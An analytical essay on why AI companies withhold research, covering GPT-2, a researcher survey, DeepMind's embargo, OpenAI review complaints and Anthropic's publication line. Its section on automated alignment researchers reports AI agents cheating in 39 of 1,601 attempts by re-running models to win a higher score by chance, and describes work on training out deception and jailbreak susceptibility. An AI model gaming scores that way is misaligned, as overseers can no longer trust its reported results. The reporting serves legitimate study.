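When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it released a paper and a smaller version of the model, then waited eight months to release the full version. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this a prime example of the controversy over publication norms. Holding back the model was a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it did little to keep the research from speeding up AI development, because rival developers could learn the general method from the paper.

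In 2020 NeurIPS required authors for the first time to submit a statement of their work's likely impact. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers.

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations in 2021 for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its guidance also discusses internal review, which can help a company find harms in time to reduce them and show regulators that it took care. But researchers may avoid a slow review, and smaller organisations may struggle to afford reviews. If a company delays a release until it has safeguards, a competitor may launch a similar system without them first.

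The consortium also warned that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and present the policy as socially responsible. It suggested a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult cases. Such experts could also tell the public whether a company's stated reason for withholding research was plausible.

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some questions. In response to one question, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing.

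Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share three parts of their work, chosen at random from seven. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said this about the trained model. Academics' and industry researchers' answers didn't differ significantly.

The 59% overstates support for secrecy, because respondents were agreeing to a discussion, not to withholding anything. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics. They insisted on sharing the idea but cared less about sharing the model. Those preferences make more sense if the concern is misuse than if it is acceleration, since sharing the idea is the dangerous part if advanced AI needs a new one.

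### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

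*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

A six-month embargo makes sense for a company that wants to use a technique before its rivals do. At the rates discussed earlier, training methods across the field become about 1.7 to 2.4 times as efficient in that time. But if advanced AI needs a new idea, the embargo does little to keep publication from speeding up its development. If others would take ten years to find that idea, publishing it after six months still gives it to them nine and a half years early.

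Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some things as openly as before. He called this a shame but understandable. He also thought slower AI progress might be a good thing, but he didn't give that as the reason for sharing less.

People at leading AI companies usually told Albergotti that secrecy doesn't affect progress, because staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be public. Figures from the data company Zeki, reported by Nolan, make this plausible. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

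But these people take what they know to other AI companies, not to universities or small safety groups. Secrecy may therefore delay rivals only briefly while keeping independent safety researchers uninformed for much longer. Someone worried about acceleration would want rivals delayed for longer and safety researchers informed sooner.

One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. This may overestimate how well a commercial review can identify valuable research. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models, so a reviewer in 2017 might have seen little worth protecting.

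### OpenAI's reviewers

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers having room to do research with no commercial use. Another former employee, however, describes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* how policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not quality. Researchers who expected trouble in review wondered whether to start a project at all.

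Similar complaints go back several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported that several people at OpenAI, including Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, had faced problems over research they wanted to publish.

WIRED later reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, described in his farewell message a tension between doing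 serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. According to an internal message quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but people expect it to take responsibility for AI's effects because it is the leading developer as well as a research institution.

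These accounts come mostly from people who left unhappy, and several are anonymous, but they agree with one another. The economics dispute is unusually informative because a study of job losses doesn't help anyone train a model or commit a crime. If OpenAI held such studies back, it can't have done so to prevent acceleration or misuse.

### Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities

Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work, which includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It puts its safety work into two other categories. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways to train models to behave well, including RLHF, and "alignment science" covers checking whether those methods work.

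Anthropic also says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is better evidence than a policy statement that Anthropic was concerned about acceleration, because an early release could have brought in customers before ChatGPT launched. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model may not have been ready to sell.

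Anthropic's rule works well if AI advances mainly through more computing, as the document predicts. A large company finds many efficiency gains, which together could be worth months of progress. The rule is less helpful if advanced AI needs a new idea, because the rule sorts research by purpose. Anthropic would probably classify a theory of how AI systems form goals as safety research, even if the theory contained that new idea.

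A company that says it keeps capabilities work private may withhold other research too. Critics have asked why a company with such a large safety team publishes so few safety papers, and they suspect it of withholding methods that rivals could use. Defenders suggest that some of this work would help attackers, or that too few people have the knowledge and time to check what is safe to release. If reviewers are that scarce, some research stays private without anyone deciding to withhold it.

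### Four motives for staying silent

A company may withhold a paper because it worries that publishing would speed up AI development, enable misuse, help competitors or hurt its reputation. The table describes a company that cares about only one of these risks, though real companies usually care about several.

| Motive | What the company holds back | Who might still see it privately | When it would publish |
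|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration risk | Anything that could bring advanced AI sooner, even if no product uses it | Independent safety researchers | When others have found it, or safety work has caught up |
| Misuse | Attack methods and dangerous models | Vetted researchers, and developers with the same weakness | When a defence exists |
| Commercial advantage | Anything a rival could use, including safety methods | Business partners under contract | When rivals have caught up |
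| Reputation | Embarrassing findings, whether or not they are technical | Very few people | When the news has improved or come out elsewhere |

Among the reasons for withholding research, fear of speeding up AI progress and the wish to protect a commercial advantage are the hardest to tell apart. A training method that halves costs would help the whole field, including rivals, so both motives favour secrecy. They lead to different decisions about a theory that no product uses. A company guarding its profits has no reason to withhold the theory, but a company worried that it supplies an idea missing from advanced AI might consider it the most dangerous research it has.

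If scaling is enough to reach advanced AI, companies that keep results secret for commercial reasons can also avoid accelerating its development, since the results most valuable to rivals are often the ones that would speed them up. This secrecy gives much less protection if advanced AI depends on an idea whose value nobody recognises yet.

A company's willingness to share research privately is better evidence of its motives than its decisions about what to publish. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to tell other developers how it makes its models harder to trick. If it refuses even under a confidentiality agreement, it is probably protecting a competitive advantage. A company worried about speeding up AI development has a good reason not to brief its rivals, but that reason doesn't extend to a small safety group that can keep the research confidential.

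The papers a company blocks can also suggest its motives. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers said the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A desire to protect its commercial advantage or reputation could explain the first decision. Commercial advantage doesn't easily explain the second, because publishing that work would have embarrassed a competitor. DeepMind might have wanted to avoid looking hostile, or to keep attackers from exploiting the weaknesses.

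If outsiders could see every decision a company made about harmless but embarrassing findings, a few of those decisions could be enough to tell whether it blocks research to avoid accelerating AI or to protect its reputation. Suppose a company worried only about acceleration would block 20% of such findings, while one protecting its reputation would block 80%. If outsiders picked three findings at random and learned that the company had blocked all three, the odds that it was protecting its reputation would rise by a factor of 4³, or 64.

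Leaks about publication decisions aren't a random sample, because employees rarely contact reporters about papers that were approved without trouble. To give outsiders better evidence, a company could report how many papers it reviewed, how many it held back, and why. It would be harder to tailor those reasons to a paper's results if the company wrote them down before anyone knew the results.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

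In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that makes the company's distinction between safety and capabilities harder to maintain. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's limits).

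Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a monitoring agent approved its code, each agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the models, and the agents shared the results and tried again.

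The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a method raises a model's score from 40% to 70%, it closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. Because that mean is zero if any one test fails to improve, an agent can't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

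The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the project paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

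Anthropic released the software that runs the agents so that others could use it to align their own models. A company interested only in commercial advantage would probably have kept such a cheap research tool to itself. The full report also includes unflattering findings, such as the cheating that monitors found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same model to get a higher score by chance.

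The announcement says the methods improved safety "without degrading capabilities", but the appendix reports lower scores on a test of following instructions for all ten behaviours, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the samples were too small for the check to reliably catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops the word "reliably" and says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. If Anthropic had published only the announcement, nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem.

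Anthropic shared less about its own products. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Outsiders can run the software on open models, but they can't repeat this test because Anthropic didn't release the early version. In its announcement, Anthropic explained why it shared the software but not why it kept the model private. Any of the four motives could explain that decision.

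Even so, the announcement may reveal something about how Anthropic trains its models. According to the announcement, the winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples, which made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's normal alignment training. If efficiency here is measured by the number of examples, the normal training uses at least 30 million. A rival couldn't do much with that figure, but it shows that readers can use two harmless published numbers to work out a third that wasn't published.

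The acceleration risk comes mainly from the software. The method doesn't require the tests to be about safety, so a developer could substitute programming tests and search for training methods that raise those scores. The report also measures which parts of the system matter. On sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't, although each figure comes from a single run. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the study as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems.

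The largest developers can probably build such tools themselves, so the release mostly helps smaller ones. Its safety benefit is greatest if scaling is enough to produce advanced AI, because the agents work on the kind of model that would be scaled. I think publication was reasonable in that case. If advanced AI requires a new idea, the study is unlikely to contain it, because the agents mostly refined known methods. For example, 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one published technique.

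Anthropic had made a similar choice earlier in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, and they also published their code. They explained that safety research has more promising directions than people to pursue them. Weak-to-strong supervision matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a solution would also help developers train models for any job where reliable answers are scarce, so I would rate its acceleration risk higher.

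Both studies involved Anthropic's fellows programme. Anthropic may treat them differently from research by its permanent staff, especially research that uses details of its products.

### What outsiders can't see

Company secrecy makes it harder to tell which pathway is right. On the capability scale described earlier, a tenfold increase in computing and a tenfold improvement in methods each raise a model's score by about 0.39 units, so when a company reports a better model without saying how it built it, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more computing. Experiments that compare old and new training methods don't solve this, because they can test only published methods and will underestimate how much methods contribute if companies are hiding their best ones.

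Reviews that favour good news also distort the published record. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Suppose half of a company's studies are favourable, and it publishes 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Three quarters of its published studies will then be favourable, even if all are accurate. The distortion could be larger, since some researchers never begin a study they expect reviewers to block.

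An independent safety researcher also can't tell whether her result is new. Her literature search may find nothing even if three companies have used the idea for a year. If there is a 50% chance that the leading companies already have her theory, in which case publishing it would cause no further acceleration, the expected acceleration from publishing halves. In the earlier worked example, that alone would make full publication better than silence.

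That calculation leaves out smaller developers, who might learn the theory only from her paper. It also leaves out the extra benefit of giving safety researchers an idea that companies are keeping secret.

She could ask a friend at one of the companies, but the friend may not be free to answer. She would also have to describe the theory, which could give the company an idea it didn't have. If the friend refuses to discuss it, she may suspect that the theory is valuable, but people with confidentiality agreements often refuse to discuss worthless ideas too.
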